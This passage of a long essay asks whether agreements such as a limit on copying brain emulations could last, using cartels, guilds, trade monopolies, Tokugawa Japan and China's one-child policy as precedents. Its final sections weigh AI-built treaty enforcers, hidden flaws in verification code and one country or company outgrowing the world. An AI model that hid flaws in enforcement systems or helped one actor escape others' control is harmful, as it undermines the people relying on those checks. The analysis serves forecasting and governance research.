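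Punishing cheating is also harder when members are unequal. A return to full competition might ruin a high-cost producer but leave a low-cost one with a decent profit, and small members may have no way to hurt a large one. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that retaliation deters cheating only if it is in the other members' interest to carry it out.

Governments also want things other than profit, such as political influence, and their patience can change quickly when they face an election or a war. *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2007) finds that cartel prices and profits fall when the discount factor, the weight given to future profits, is lower and also when it is more volatile.

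The simple model can't predict how long a cartel will last. In the model, if nothing changes, members can collude forever if they are patient enough, and otherwise they never start. Real cartels start and then stop, so a forecaster needs to look at how long past cartels lasted.

### Five years on average

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the main studies of private cartels. In most of these studies, cartels lasted about four to ten years on average, and the paper puts the overall average at about five. This is not especially short for a business arrangement. The paper cites a finding that 61.5 percent of firms entering American industries left within five years.

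Many cartels collapse within a year and many others last five to ten years, with fewer ending in between. Among 42 international cartels from the 1990s, about twice as many lasted four to six years as lasted only one, and a few lasted much longer. Depending on the study, 12 to 37 percent of cartels survived at least ten years.

In the 19 industries that Levenstein and Suslow examine most closely, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels and failed bargaining about a quarter. The world wars ended 15 percent, and legal action a little over 10 percent. Cheating ended fewer than a tenth, though economists used to think that secret cheating was the main threat. George Stigler argued in 1964 that members would undercut each other until the agreement fell apart. In larger studies, cheating accounts for between 24 and 59 percent of breakups, but those figures include open disagreements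 between members.

Successful cartels worked hard to prevent cheating. Some sold everything through a joint agency, so no member could offer a secret discount. American sugar refiners had an institute that heard accusations and let the accused firm defend itself. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, senior executives set the policy and their subordinates compared sales figures every month. A company that exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from one that had fallen short.

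Some groups also got better with practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel in 1894. They formed a stronger one in 1906, and it lasted fifty years.

The number of members has mattered less than the formula suggests. In Richard Posner's sample of American cartels, which the survey includes, 52 percent of those with ten members or fewer lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of larger ones. An American beer cartel with more than 500 participants lasted nine years. Large cartels almost always relied on a trade association, which could monitor members. As with treaties, the count omits large groups that never reached an agreement.

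### Cartels that the authorities caught

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a later study by Levenstein and Suslow (2010), finds that 81 international cartels convicted by American or European authorities after 1990 lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Levenstein and Suslow estimate each cartel's hazard, the chance that it breaks up in a given year if it has survived until then. They distinguish breakups that the authorities caused from "natural deaths", in which members fell out, lost ground to outsiders or decided to confess.

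The hazard from both causes rose significantly after 1995. That year an informant inside the food company Archer Daniels Midland helped the FBI break up a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive. The United States had recently begun to offer automatic amnesty to the first member that confessed before an investigation started, and the European Union introduced its own amnesty in 1996. A member that cheated on the cartel could now confess and escape punishment while its partners paid the fines.

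The study probably exaggerates the change. It includes only cartels that were still active after 1990, so it leaves out any that broke up earlier. This makes cartels look less likely to break up before 1990 than they were.

About a third of the cartels had a compensation scheme like the one for citric acid, and these were significantly less likely to die naturally. Only 19 percent ever punished a member for cheating, for example with a price war, and those that did were more likely to die naturally. The authors conclude that a cartel that has to punish its members is not stable.

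This finding doesn't mean that punishment destroys cartels. Serious disagreements could cause both the price war and the breakup, and the data show only whether a cartel ever punished anyone, not when. The finding also fits the repeated-game model, in which a threat that works never has to be carried out, and nearly all the cartels could threaten retaliation.

Patience mattered too, as the model predicts. Cartels were more likely to break up when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments, but changes in market interest rates had no clear effect. This suggests that one desperate government may be a greater danger to a treaty than a general rise in impatience.

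### How selection distorts the averages

Brazilian cartels look much more fragile. *The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil* (Burnier da Silveira, 2025) covers all 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022. They lasted four years on average, but the median was one year. About a fifth lasted less than three months, while cartels in cement, salt and marine hoses lasted around twenty years. Some of the short ones may have been attempts to rig the bidding for a single public contract, with no need to continue afterward.

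Both datasets leave out cartels that nobody caught, and it is hard to say which way this biases the averages. A cartel that collapses after a month may never attract attention. Suppose that half of all cartels last one year and half last nine, and that each year of operation carries a 10 percent chance of leaving evidence that prosecutors later find. They would find 10 percent of the short cartels and 61 percent of the long ones. The average duration among those they found would be 7.9 years, although the true average was 5. (These numbers are invented.)

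The best-run cartels may be the hardest to detect. Prosecutors can count only the years they can prove, and they cut some cartels short by catching them. Tougher enforcement can raise the average duration of detected cartels for a while. Levenstein and Suslow cite a model by Harrington and Chang in which weak cartels collapse as soon as the risk of conviction rises, leaving the long-lived ones to be caught.

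### OPEC and De Beers

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has lasted since 1960 partly because its members are governments, which competition authorities cannot prosecute. Saudi Arabia has also helped it last, because Saudi oil is cheap to produce and the country can change its output a great deal. Between 1981 and 1985, Saudi Arabia cut production by more than half to support the price while other members exceeded their quotas. It then gave up and pumped more, and the price roughly halved in 1986. A member willing to bear most of the cost of restraint, and able to hurt the others if they take advantage, can hold together a cartel that equal members could not.

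OPEC's age is only weak evidence of how much it has restrained production. Its members have often produced more than they agreed to, and it has never included every large producer. The United States, which is not a member, now produces more oil than any country in OPEC.

OPEC's recent troubles are mostly about bargaining. The United Arab Emirates left in May 2026. On 29 November, OPEC and its allies, including Russia, failed to settle their output policy for 2027 (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*). The group had planned to base its targets on a review of how much each member could produce. The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq said was too low.

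Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026) reports that Iraq, a founding member of OPEC, was considering suspending its membership. Its oil ministry denied this and asked for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, according to EconoTimes' *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026). A limit on em copies could lead to similar disputes if each region's quota depended on how many ems it could run, because every region would have a reason to exaggerate its capacity.

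The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down, the longest run in the 2006 survey. De Beers sold most of the world's rough diamonds through one channel, which left producers little opportunity to undercut each other. It also brought new producers into the cartel. When Zaire began to sell its own diamonds in 1981, De Beers drove down the price of similar stones, and Zaire rejoined two years later. So a cartel that punishes defectors can survive if one member is strong enough to win quickly.

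De Beers stopped trying to control the world's diamond supply around 2000, after large producers had begun to sell independently. Laboratories have since learned to make diamonds cheaply, and the company's control of mines did little to protect it from that competition. Reuters' *De Beers CEO sees sale of diamond firm in 'weeks not months'* (2026) reports that the mining group Anglo American put De Beers up for sale in 2024 amid falling prices and the spread of synthetic stones. By July 2026 Anglo was discussing a price of about $1 billion, a fraction of the company's former value, according to Bloomberg's *Anglo said to be in talks to sell De Beers for about $1bn* (2026).

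### Would cartels last longer if the law left them alone?

One reading of the record is that cartels usually fail because nobody outside the group will enforce their agreements. Another is that they often last for years even though authorities try to break them up, so states that could agree openly should coordinate more successfully.

The 2010 study seems to support the second reading. Antitrust intervention ended almost 80 percent of its 81 cartels, and only about a sixth broke up before the authorities acted. But the study includes only cartels that the authorities convicted, so legal action was bound to have ended many of them. Some cartels were also failing before anyone confessed. The French company Rhône-Poulenc reported a cartel in methionine, a feed additive, after a large producer had refused to join and the cartel had lost most of its effect on prices. The company did not report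 another cartel, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

Legal cartels offer a better test, although the samples differ in many other ways.

| Cartels | Legal? | Number | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, 1920–39 | Mostly, but courts would not enforce them | 71 | 8.3, or 3.7 without those that the Second World War cut short |
| American export associations, 1918–65 | Yes | 125 | 5.3 (median) |
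| Japanese export cartels, 1967–72 | Yes, with government support | 40 | 10 |
| American prosecutions, 1955–97 | No | 1,348 | 5.4 |
| International, convicted after 1990 | No | 81 | 8.1 |
| Brazilian, 1999–2022 | No | 120 | 4 |

Legal cartels did not clearly outlast illegal ones. The Japanese cartels, which lasted longest, had active help from the state, as many guilds did. Help with enforcement therefore seems to matter more than permission to collude. But many cartels without that help lasted for years by enforcing their own rules. In the 2010 study, 80 percent of the cartels exchanged information about sales, production or prices. It is too pessimistic to assume that an agreement must fail without a government to enforce it, at least if the members are few and can see what the others are doing.

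Few cartels last for decades. Of the 81 cartels, only a third of those that survived beyond five years survived beyond ten. If a third of the survivors got through each further five years, about one in 20,000 five-year-old cartels would reach fifty. The diamond, shipping and Swedish beer cartels all lasted that long, so a few cartels must be much less likely to break up than the rest. But scholars choose such cases because they are remarkable, and a forecaster would need specific reasons to expect a new agreement to last as long.

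An agreement that lasted five years would cover the whole em era if that era took only a year or two. But outsiders could also gain market share much faster. Chinese producers outside the vitamin B6 cartel raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the members gave up the cartel the following year. If output elsewhere stayed constant, a region whose output doubled every month would go from 3 to 48 percent of world output in about five months.

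## Guilds, state monopolies and closed countries

Most cartels break up within about ten years, but European merchants and craftsmen used guilds to limit competition for nearly nine hundred years. A guild was an association of people in the same occupation, such as weaving or baking. In most towns only its members could legally practise that occupation, and the guild decided who could join. Unlike most modern cartels, it could ask a court to punish people who ignored its rules.

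In *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness*, the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie (2020) draws on 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies from the late tenth to the late nineteenth century. About 12,000 describe something a guild did, such as banning a tool, and the rest are numbers, such as entry fees. Ogilvie warns that the collection covers only a fraction of the tens of thousands of guilds that existed, because few left detailed records.

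### How guilds kept competitors out

Guilds were expensive to join. Across 1,102 guilds, the right to run a workshop as a master cost an average of 276 days of a labourer's wages. Masters' sons paid less than half of what other local applicants paid. Nearly all guilds refused women and Jews, and many refused migrants or people of illegitimate birth. In a sample of 47 towns, guild masters headed only about 36 percent of households.

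Masters also agreed not to compete for workers. In one German guild, a master could not give his workers a hot drink at the end of the day, because other masters might then have had to do the same. Many guilds limited how much each workshop could produce. Where records allow a comparison, Ogilvie finds that guild prices averaged 47 percent above competitive prices. Such records are rare, and people may have been more likely to write down the worst cases, so the true average could be lower.

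Rulers enforced these privileges and took a share of the profits as taxes, gifts and cheap loans. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) reports that a German court in 1669 fined a weaver a maidservant's yearly wage for letting a female servant weave, and that a Bohemian court in 1662 fined three villagers just for buying cheap clothes from unlicensed tailors.

Guilds could survive even when they cost the public more than their members gained. Suppose 30 masters each gain 100 coins from a guild and 5,000 customers each lose 1 coin. The customers lose 5,000 coins in total and the masters gain only 3,000, but no customer would spend a week petitioning the ruler to save 1 coin. The masters' coordination therefore lasted partly because customers could not coordinate against it.

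### Did guilds last because they were useful?

If guilds benefited almost everyone, their long history would be poor evidence that costly restraints can last. S. R. Epstein (1998) argues in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that their main purpose was training. A master who spent years teaching an apprentice risked losing him as soon as he became useful, and an apprentice risked working for years and learning little. Guilds enforced the bargain between them. Trained workers travelled from town to town and spread new techniques. Epstein cites an estimate that labour productivity in guild-controlled fine woollen production rose by about 240 percent between the late thirteenth and seventeenth centuries, or roughly 0.3 percent a year.

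Ogilvie challenged this view with a study of wool weavers in Württemberg, in southern Germany. Epstein (2008) objected in *Craft guilds in the pre‐modern economy* that these weavers were not typical of European industry. Ogilvie (2008) replied in *Rehabilitating the guilds* that an institution can survive for centuries by rewarding powerful people, and that many crafts did well without guilds. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, she adds that 60 percent of Italian guilds had no training requirements, and that a third to a half of guild apprentices dropped out.

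Some guilds clearly trained people, but the success of unguilded crafts suggests that guilds didn't need a monopoly to do it. It is harder to say how much guilds slowed growth. Ogilvie finds that England and the Low Countries, which had the weakest guilds, grew fastest. In a review of her book *The European Guilds*, the historian Jan de Vries (2019) calls it premature to credit weak guilds for this, because north-western Europe differed from the rest of Europe in so many other ways.

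### How restrictions leaked

In 1736, only 32 percent of Vienna's more than 10,000 master craftsmen belonged to guilds. Epstein takes such figures as evidence that guilds had little power over the market. Ogilvie replies that driving people into illegal work is itself a large effect. In 1706, unlicensed wigmakers in Paris were paying guild officials bribes worth one to two years of a trained worker's wages. They would have had little reason to pay if nobody enforced the rules.

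A simple calculation shows what enforcement had to achieve. Suppose that a product costs 1 from an unlicensed producer and 1.47 from a guild member. Buying illegally costs an extra *t* in travel and carries a probability *q* of a fine *F*. The customer buys illegally when

0.47 > *t* + *qF*

If *t* is 0.1 and *F* is 5, courts can deter illegal purchases by catching about 7.4 percent of them. A ban on ems would be much harder to enforce this way. If an em cost a hundredth of a human's wage, an employer would save 99 times the em's cost by breaking the law. Even if the courts caught every offender, the fine would have to be about a hundred times the em's cost.

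Producers could also leave town. After about 1500, much industry in England and the Low Countries moved to the countryside. Merchants from many cities wanted to do business there, so no one city could enforce its rules. In the Flemish district of Hondschoote, tens of thousands of unguilded producers and traders outcompeted the guilds of the Flemish towns. The Rhineland was divided among many small states, so entrepreneurs opposed by a guild could get a factory permit from a neighbouring ruler.

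New techniques escaped local control in the same way. Epstein reports that Danzig's authorities suppressed a ribbon loom around 1579. An inventor patented it in Holland in 1604, and weavers in London were using it about ten years later. But Ogilvie reports that most European governments banned imports of the cheap ribbons it made, which protected their own ribbon makers.

Most of Europe kept guilds for centuries, even though it had many competing states and no central authority. This is a problem for the argument that places with costly rules soon lose out to places without them. Import bans helped guilds survive, but slow growth probably helped more. Even in England, income per person took roughly four centuries to double, from about 1400 to 1800, so a ruler elsewhere who protected guilds lost very little ground in his lifetime. A region whose economy doubled every month would gain a factor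 of two on its rivals in one month.

Governments eventually abolished most guilds by law. France did so in 1791, after its revolution, and then abolished them in many of the countries it conquered. Austria and many German states kept theirs until the 1860s or later, and the last European guilds closed in 1883. Competition also contributed to their decline. England's old guild towns lost ground to Birmingham, Manchester and other places where guilds were absent or powerless. Ogilvie says only a quarter of the English guilds of 1500 survived to 1600.

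### The East India Company and its interlopers

In 1600, a charter gave the English East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The company could seize the ships and goods of "interlopers", English merchants who traded there without its permission. But the ocean was much harder to police than a town, and the government sometimes licensed the company's rivals, as Charles I did in the 1630s.

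Thomas Pitt, one of the most persistent interlopers, began trading in Bengal in the 1670s. The company had him arrested and fined, but he went back. In the 1690s it gave up and made him governor of Madras. The company found it cheaper to share its profits with Pitt than to keep fighting him, much as a cartel might bring in a new producer.

The monopoly also depended on what the government could get for it. In 1698 Parliament authorised a second company, whose investors lent the state £2 million. The two companies competed until they merged in 1709, and the combined company made further loans in return for more secure privileges. The government had sold the same privilege twice, but the bargain otherwise resembled the one between guilds and rulers.

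English law didn't bind foreigners. The Dutch had founded their own East India Company in 1602, and the French and Danes also traded in Asia. In 1722 the Habsburg emperor chartered a company at Ostend, in what is now Belgium, which hired British and Dutch sailors who knew the route. Britain and the Netherlands pressed him to suspend it, and he did so in 1727 in return for their support for his chosen heir. Within a few years some of its former traders were working for a new Swedish company.

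Much of the tea these foreign companies brought to Europe ended up in Britain, where high taxes made smuggling profitable. By the early 1780s smugglers may have supplied more than half of the tea the British drank. In 1784 the government cut the tax on tea from over 100 percent to 12.5 percent, and legal sales more than doubled.

Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants in 1813 and ended the company's monopoly on trade with China in 1833. By then manufacturers and merchants outside London wanted to sell to Asia themselves. The Indian monopoly had legally lasted more than two centuries, but it never applied to foreign merchants and often failed to keep out English ones.

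### Did Japan give up guns?

Tokugawa Japan seems to have given up a powerful technology, the gun. Portuguese traders brought guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, where a local swordsmith soon copied them, and they became important in Japan's civil wars. The Tokugawa family won control of the country and founded a military government, the shogunate, in 1603. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text, notes that the shogunate tightly restricted the making and ownership of weapons.

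In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that after 1637 the Japanese turned from guns back to swords for over 200 years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Writers on gun control and disarmament still repeat the story.

Tamara Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have rejected the idea that Japan gave up guns. An order of 1588, before the shogunate, told peasants to surrender their weapons, but in practice it mainly restricted who could wear a sword in public. Peasants kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from wild boar and deer. In one lord's domain, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the warriors had 200. Another lord counted 1,630 peasant-owned guns in part of his domain in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641.

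The shogunate did suppress war between the lords. It made them spend alternate years in its capital, Edo, and keep their families there as hostages. It also required them to store guns in case it needed their armies. Without wars, nobody had much reason to improve the guns, and most were still old-fashioned matchlocks in the 1850s. Japan is therefore a good example of a central authority stopping an arms race among its subjects, but not of people giving up a weapon.

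The shogunate also limited contact with foreigners. In 1635 it banned Japanese people from travelling abroad, on pain of death. In 1639 it expelled the Portuguese, whom it blamed for spreading Christianity. When envoys from Portuguese Macau came to ask for trade the next year, officials executed 61 of them and sent the rest home to report it. From 1641 the Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade, and only on a small artificial island at Nagasaki.

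Many historians now think "closed country" is a misleading name for Japan's policy. Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki too, and certain lords handled trade with Korea and the Ryukyu Islands, south of Japan. The lords of Satsuma, who controlled the Ryukyu trade, also smuggled Chinese goods into Japan. But the restrictions kept out nearly all Europeans for more than two centuries.

They ended because a foreign power became too strong to turn away. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in 1853 and returned with a larger fleet in 1854, when the shogunate signed a treaty opening two ports. The shogunate fell in 1868. Japan's success in stopping competition at home had brought a long peace, which left it unable to resist foreign steamships with modern guns.

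### The Ming ban on private sea trade

China's Ming dynasty had a central government and a large bureaucracy, but it had more trouble controlling its coast. In 1371 the first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade. Foreigners could trade only as part of official missions that brought tribute. The government sent out enormous fleets of its own between 1405 and 1433, then stopped.

Many families in the coastal provinces lived by trade and kept trading illegally. In 1547 the court sent an official named Zhu Wan to enforce the ban. His forces destroyed a large smuggling port, and he had nearly a hundred captives executed. Powerful local families who profited from smuggling then got him dismissed, and he killed himself. Pirate raids became much worse in the 1550s. The Chinese called the raiders Japanese, but many were Chinese smugglers, and one of their leaders ran his business from Japan.

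In 1567 the court legalised private trade through one port in Fujian, though trade with Japan remained illegal. The raids died down around the same time. Some historians think this was because smugglers could now make a legal living, while others give more credit to the generals who had defeated the largest bands. Either way, control of the territory was not enough to enforce the ban, because many of the people meant to help enforce it were making money by breaking it.

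### China's one-child policy

The closest precedent for a limit on copying ems is a limit on having children. China introduced its one-child policy nationwide in 1980. Officials issued birth permits and fined couples who broke the rules, often more than a year's income. They forced some women to have abortions. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations.

The government soon allowed exceptions. From 1984, most provinces let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, and many ethnic minorities could have two or more. Other couples hid children from the authorities. The 2010 census counted about 13 million unregistered people, many born in breach of the policy. Some women gave birth in Hong Kong, partly because the children could live there permanently. Births there to mainland couples rose from a few hundred in 2001 to more than 35,000 in 2011.

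It is hard to say how much the policy reduced births. Chinese officials have claimed that it prevented 400 million births. Many demographers think this is far too high, because fertility had already fallen from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to under three by 1979. Thailand's fertility fell about as far as China's without a legal limit. A few demographers defend estimates closer to the official figure.

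China's government chose to end its one-child policy because the workforce had begun to shrink and the population was ageing. It allowed two children from 2016 and three from 2021. Births still fell by about half between 2016 and 2023. By then most couples didn't want the extra children that the policy had forbidden.

China could keep the limit for 35 years partly because no rival could exploit it quickly. If another country's population had grown one percentage point faster each year, it would have grown about 42 percent relative to China's over that time. An em population that doubled every month would gain that much in about two weeks.

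### Does control of territory explain what lasted?

One hypothesis is that a restriction lasts where a single authority controls the territory, and fails when outsiders can get in or pull ahead.

| Restriction | How long it lasted | How people got around it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilds in Austria and many German states | From the Middle Ages to the 1860s or later | Unlicensed and rural producers | Governments, after long political conflict |
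| English monopoly on trade with India | 1600–1813 | Interlopers and foreign companies | Parliament, under pressure from other merchants |
| Ming ban on private sea trade | 1371–1567 | Smuggling by coastal families | The court legalised most of the trade |
| Tokugawa limits on foreign contact | 1639–1854 | Smuggling | American warships |
| One-child policy | 1980–2015 | Hidden children and births abroad | The government, worried about ageing |

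Japan fits the hypothesis best. French conquest also ended guilds in several countries. But in four of the five rows, the authority that had imposed or protected the restriction gave it up without being forced to by a foreign army. Guilds lasted longest, even though no one ruled all of Europe. It seems to matter at least as much whether those in power still want the restriction and whether the people who enforce it gain from doing so. These cases are famous partly because they lasted, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often such restrictions fail early.

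A country's ban on copying ems could therefore last for decades if its rulers wanted it and no other country allowed copying. If another country did, the ban would face the same threat that Tokugawa Japan faced, but within months. A world government would have no outsiders to fear, so its ban could last as long as its rulers supported it. But they might stop supporting it. Guilds paid princes to protect them, whereas a ruler who banned copying would give up an enormous source of tax revenue.

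## Would advanced technology make coordination easier?

Guild courts, naval patrols and weapons inspections all relied on people, whom smugglers could bribe and governments could mislead. If AI did most of the world's work, including enforcing agreements, past agreements might be a poor guide to future ones. That depends on why agreements fail and whether better technology would remove the cause.

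### Two obstacles between rational rivals

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fight, since war destroys things that the two sides could have shared. Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *c*_A and *c*_B. A can expect *p* − *c*_A from a war and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*_B, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives A between

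*p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed prize by fighting. Neither side would then expect to do better by fighting than by accepting a split that gives A anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on a split, and either could also prevent an agreement to limit the copying of ems (brain emulations).

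One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and it can often get a better deal by misrepresenting them. If A puts its own chance of winning at *p*_A and B puts its own at *p*_B, no split satisfies both when

*p*_A + *p*_B − 1 > *c*_A + *c*_B

In 1904 Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. If "almost certain" meant 90 percent, the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to 140 percent, so they could have agreed only if they expected their combined losses from war to equal at least 40 percent of the value of what they were fighting over. Japan had much better intelligence about the balance of forces. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have made its own victory less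 likely by explaining how it planned to win.

The other obstacle is commitment. Even if both sides know everything, a deal can fail because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Suppose the rest of the world would beat the region that permits copying with probability 0.99 today but only 0.1 in a year. Suppose also that the rest of the world would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting, whether or not it won. It could then expect 0.89 from fighting now and nothing from fighting in a year. The region could promise to hand over 0.89 permanently, and both sides would prefer that to war, but the region would have no reason to keep its promise once it was stronger.

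A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A then needs at least 0.6 of what is in dispute to hold back, but B will leave it no more than 0.5. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. Past peace would be less reassuring for states racing to build superintelligence, because the balance of power between them might change every month.

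### Proving one thing without revealing the rest

Assadi suggests that governments might use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind man that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise she has to guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

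A government might similarly prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack without revealing how to destroy them, or that a data centre had run no unlicensed ems without revealing what else it had run. This would ease the trade-off that made past inspections dangerous. But the proof applies only to the data that the government supplies, so other countries would still have to search for hidden data centres, perhaps by tracking chips or electricity.

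Resolve is harder to prove than military strength. Fearon points out that if leaders lose nothing by making a threat, one who is bluffing will make the same threat as one who isn't, so the other side learns nothing from it. Leaders can make threats more convincing by mobilising troops, but this may start the war they hoped to avoid. A reliable lie detector would be much safer. Today's are not reliable, and a government could get round a better one by sending an envoy who sincerely believed its bluff. Assadi warns that technology might improve deception as much as transparency, and he thinks nobody should be very confident about which effect will be greater.

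### Deposits and jointly built enforcers

The simplest way to make a promise believable is to leave a deposit. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and his colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should pay a large sum into escrow and lose it if they break the rules. Cryptographic services can already hold money this way without a bank, though so far their main users are criminals.

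A deposit deters cheating only while it is worth more than the gain from cheating. If a region deposited a full year's output and then started copying ems, so that its economy doubled every month, the extra output would cover the deposit within about four months. Someone would also have to decide whether the region had broken the rules, and the region would dispute the decision.

A stronger proposal, from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), is for states with different values to jointly design AI systems that pursue a compromise between them, and to give those systems the military power to enforce it. In the war example, the region could do this while it was still weak, and the enforcer would make it keep paying after it became strong. But the enforcer would have to grow as fast as the region, or the region would eventually be able to defeat it.

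Each side would also have to trust a machine that its rival had helped to build. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers try to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent to experts. The 2015 scenario was a disarmament deal in which two states had agreed on a detector that would reveal only whether an object was a nuclear weapon. Contestants had to write code that seemed to work in tests but later accepted fakes, so that a state could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. The winning program changed how much data the detector analysed, which allowed an object with very little nuclear material to pass.

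The researcher Lennart Heim told Assadi that this trick might not have worked in a programming language that lets people prove mathematically what their code does. But the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved. An AI that commanded an army would be far more complicated than a yes-or-no detector, and a hidden flaw in it would be far more dangerous.

### Could AIs read each other's code?

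Some writers expect advanced AIs to make binding promises by showing each other their code. Suppose two AIs each follow the rule "cooperate if the other's code shows that it will cooperate with me." An AI that planned to cheat would need different code, and its partner would notice this when it checked the code before acting.

Assadi's main objection is that this requires code that an AI can understand. Today's systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings learned in training. Two such AIs could exchange all these settings and still not know what the other would do in an unfamiliar situation. Assadi suggests that future AIs might understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains. But he allows that they might redesign themselves to be easier to understand, since an AI that others could trust would get better deals.

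Even if code were perfectly readable, a government could show its rival one program and run another. The rival would have to inspect the computers to find out, which would bring back the difficulties of inspection.

### Institutions that AI could keep stable

China's Ming ban on sea trade failed partly because powerful coastal families profited from smuggling. An AI official would have no family business to protect. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove many of the weaknesses that have brought governments down. AI systems need not age or die, so they would avoid struggles over succession. If they did all the essential work, including that of soldiers and police, human supporters could not bring down a regime by changing sides.

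These systems would also need to keep the same goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing many copies of the original system, regularly resetting working systems to a tested state and deciding difficult cases by majority vote. If each of three systems has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. With five systems, that falls to about 0.001 percent. But extra votes would not help if the systems all made the same mistake because of a shared flaw, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest using systems with somewhat different backgrounds.

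They think an institution of this kind could last for millions of years. They are more confident that computers could preserve information than that AI systems would keep their intended goals, and they note that nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI the right goals. The institution would probably also need to stop anyone from leaving for space without permission, at least until it controlled the resources there.

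However, Finnveden and colleagues' argument assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have already agreed to create the institution. They explain how an agreement could last but say much less about how states would reach one. They consider disagreement a significantly larger obstacle than cost, and point out that the founders could begin with a few decades of stability and extend it as they became more certain of what they wanted.

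A permanent agreement could be harder to reach. A government may accept a treaty it dislikes because it can leave later, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. It would bargain much harder over an agreement that its successors could never change.

### Could one country or company outgrow everyone else?

Coordination might not need everyone's consent. If one country came to produce nearly everything, it could impose limits on the others. The result would count as a world government in Assadi's lower bound.

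In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought describes how this could happen without an attack. At present, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same share of world output. AI and robots could change this by letting a country turn its output into more workers, who would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought uses the formula

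*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. Suppose that a leader starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 10 percent a year at first, while everyone else forms one bloc on the same formula.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
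| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader gains most of its advantage in the last year, when its economy is growing very fast. After 9.9 years, its output would double in less than three weeks. The formula makes output infinite after ten years, so no real economy could follow it to the end. If growth hit physical limits after nine years, the leader would have 86 percent of world output, and the others could start to catch up.

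The leader also needs to start with more than half of world output, or the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about 25 percent, though Forethought suggests that a gain like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution might raise its share to about 70 percent. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half, but a coalition that left everyone else behind might then split, with the larger part outgrowing the smaller. Forethought suggests that AI could help the members commit to staying together. AI could therefore help such a coalition dominate the rest of the world, as well as help the whole world agree.

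New technology would probably spread. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most factories and workers are, and those factories would build many of the new robots. The American government would have to block a great deal of profitable trade to stop the spread. A commenter on Forethought's essay argues that leaks would become rare once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets. This is plausible for research secrets, but a foreign company could still buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

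Space has far more resources than the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so a country might make its lead permanent by claiming resources there. But a country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of those resources, unless the first to arrive could keep others out.

Forethought also considers a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. If it acquired $1 trillion of machines and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If they doubled once a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then. Forethought originally estimated that doubling would take about a year, though it now considers much faster doubling more plausible. The company would also have to stop governments from intervening while it overtook them.

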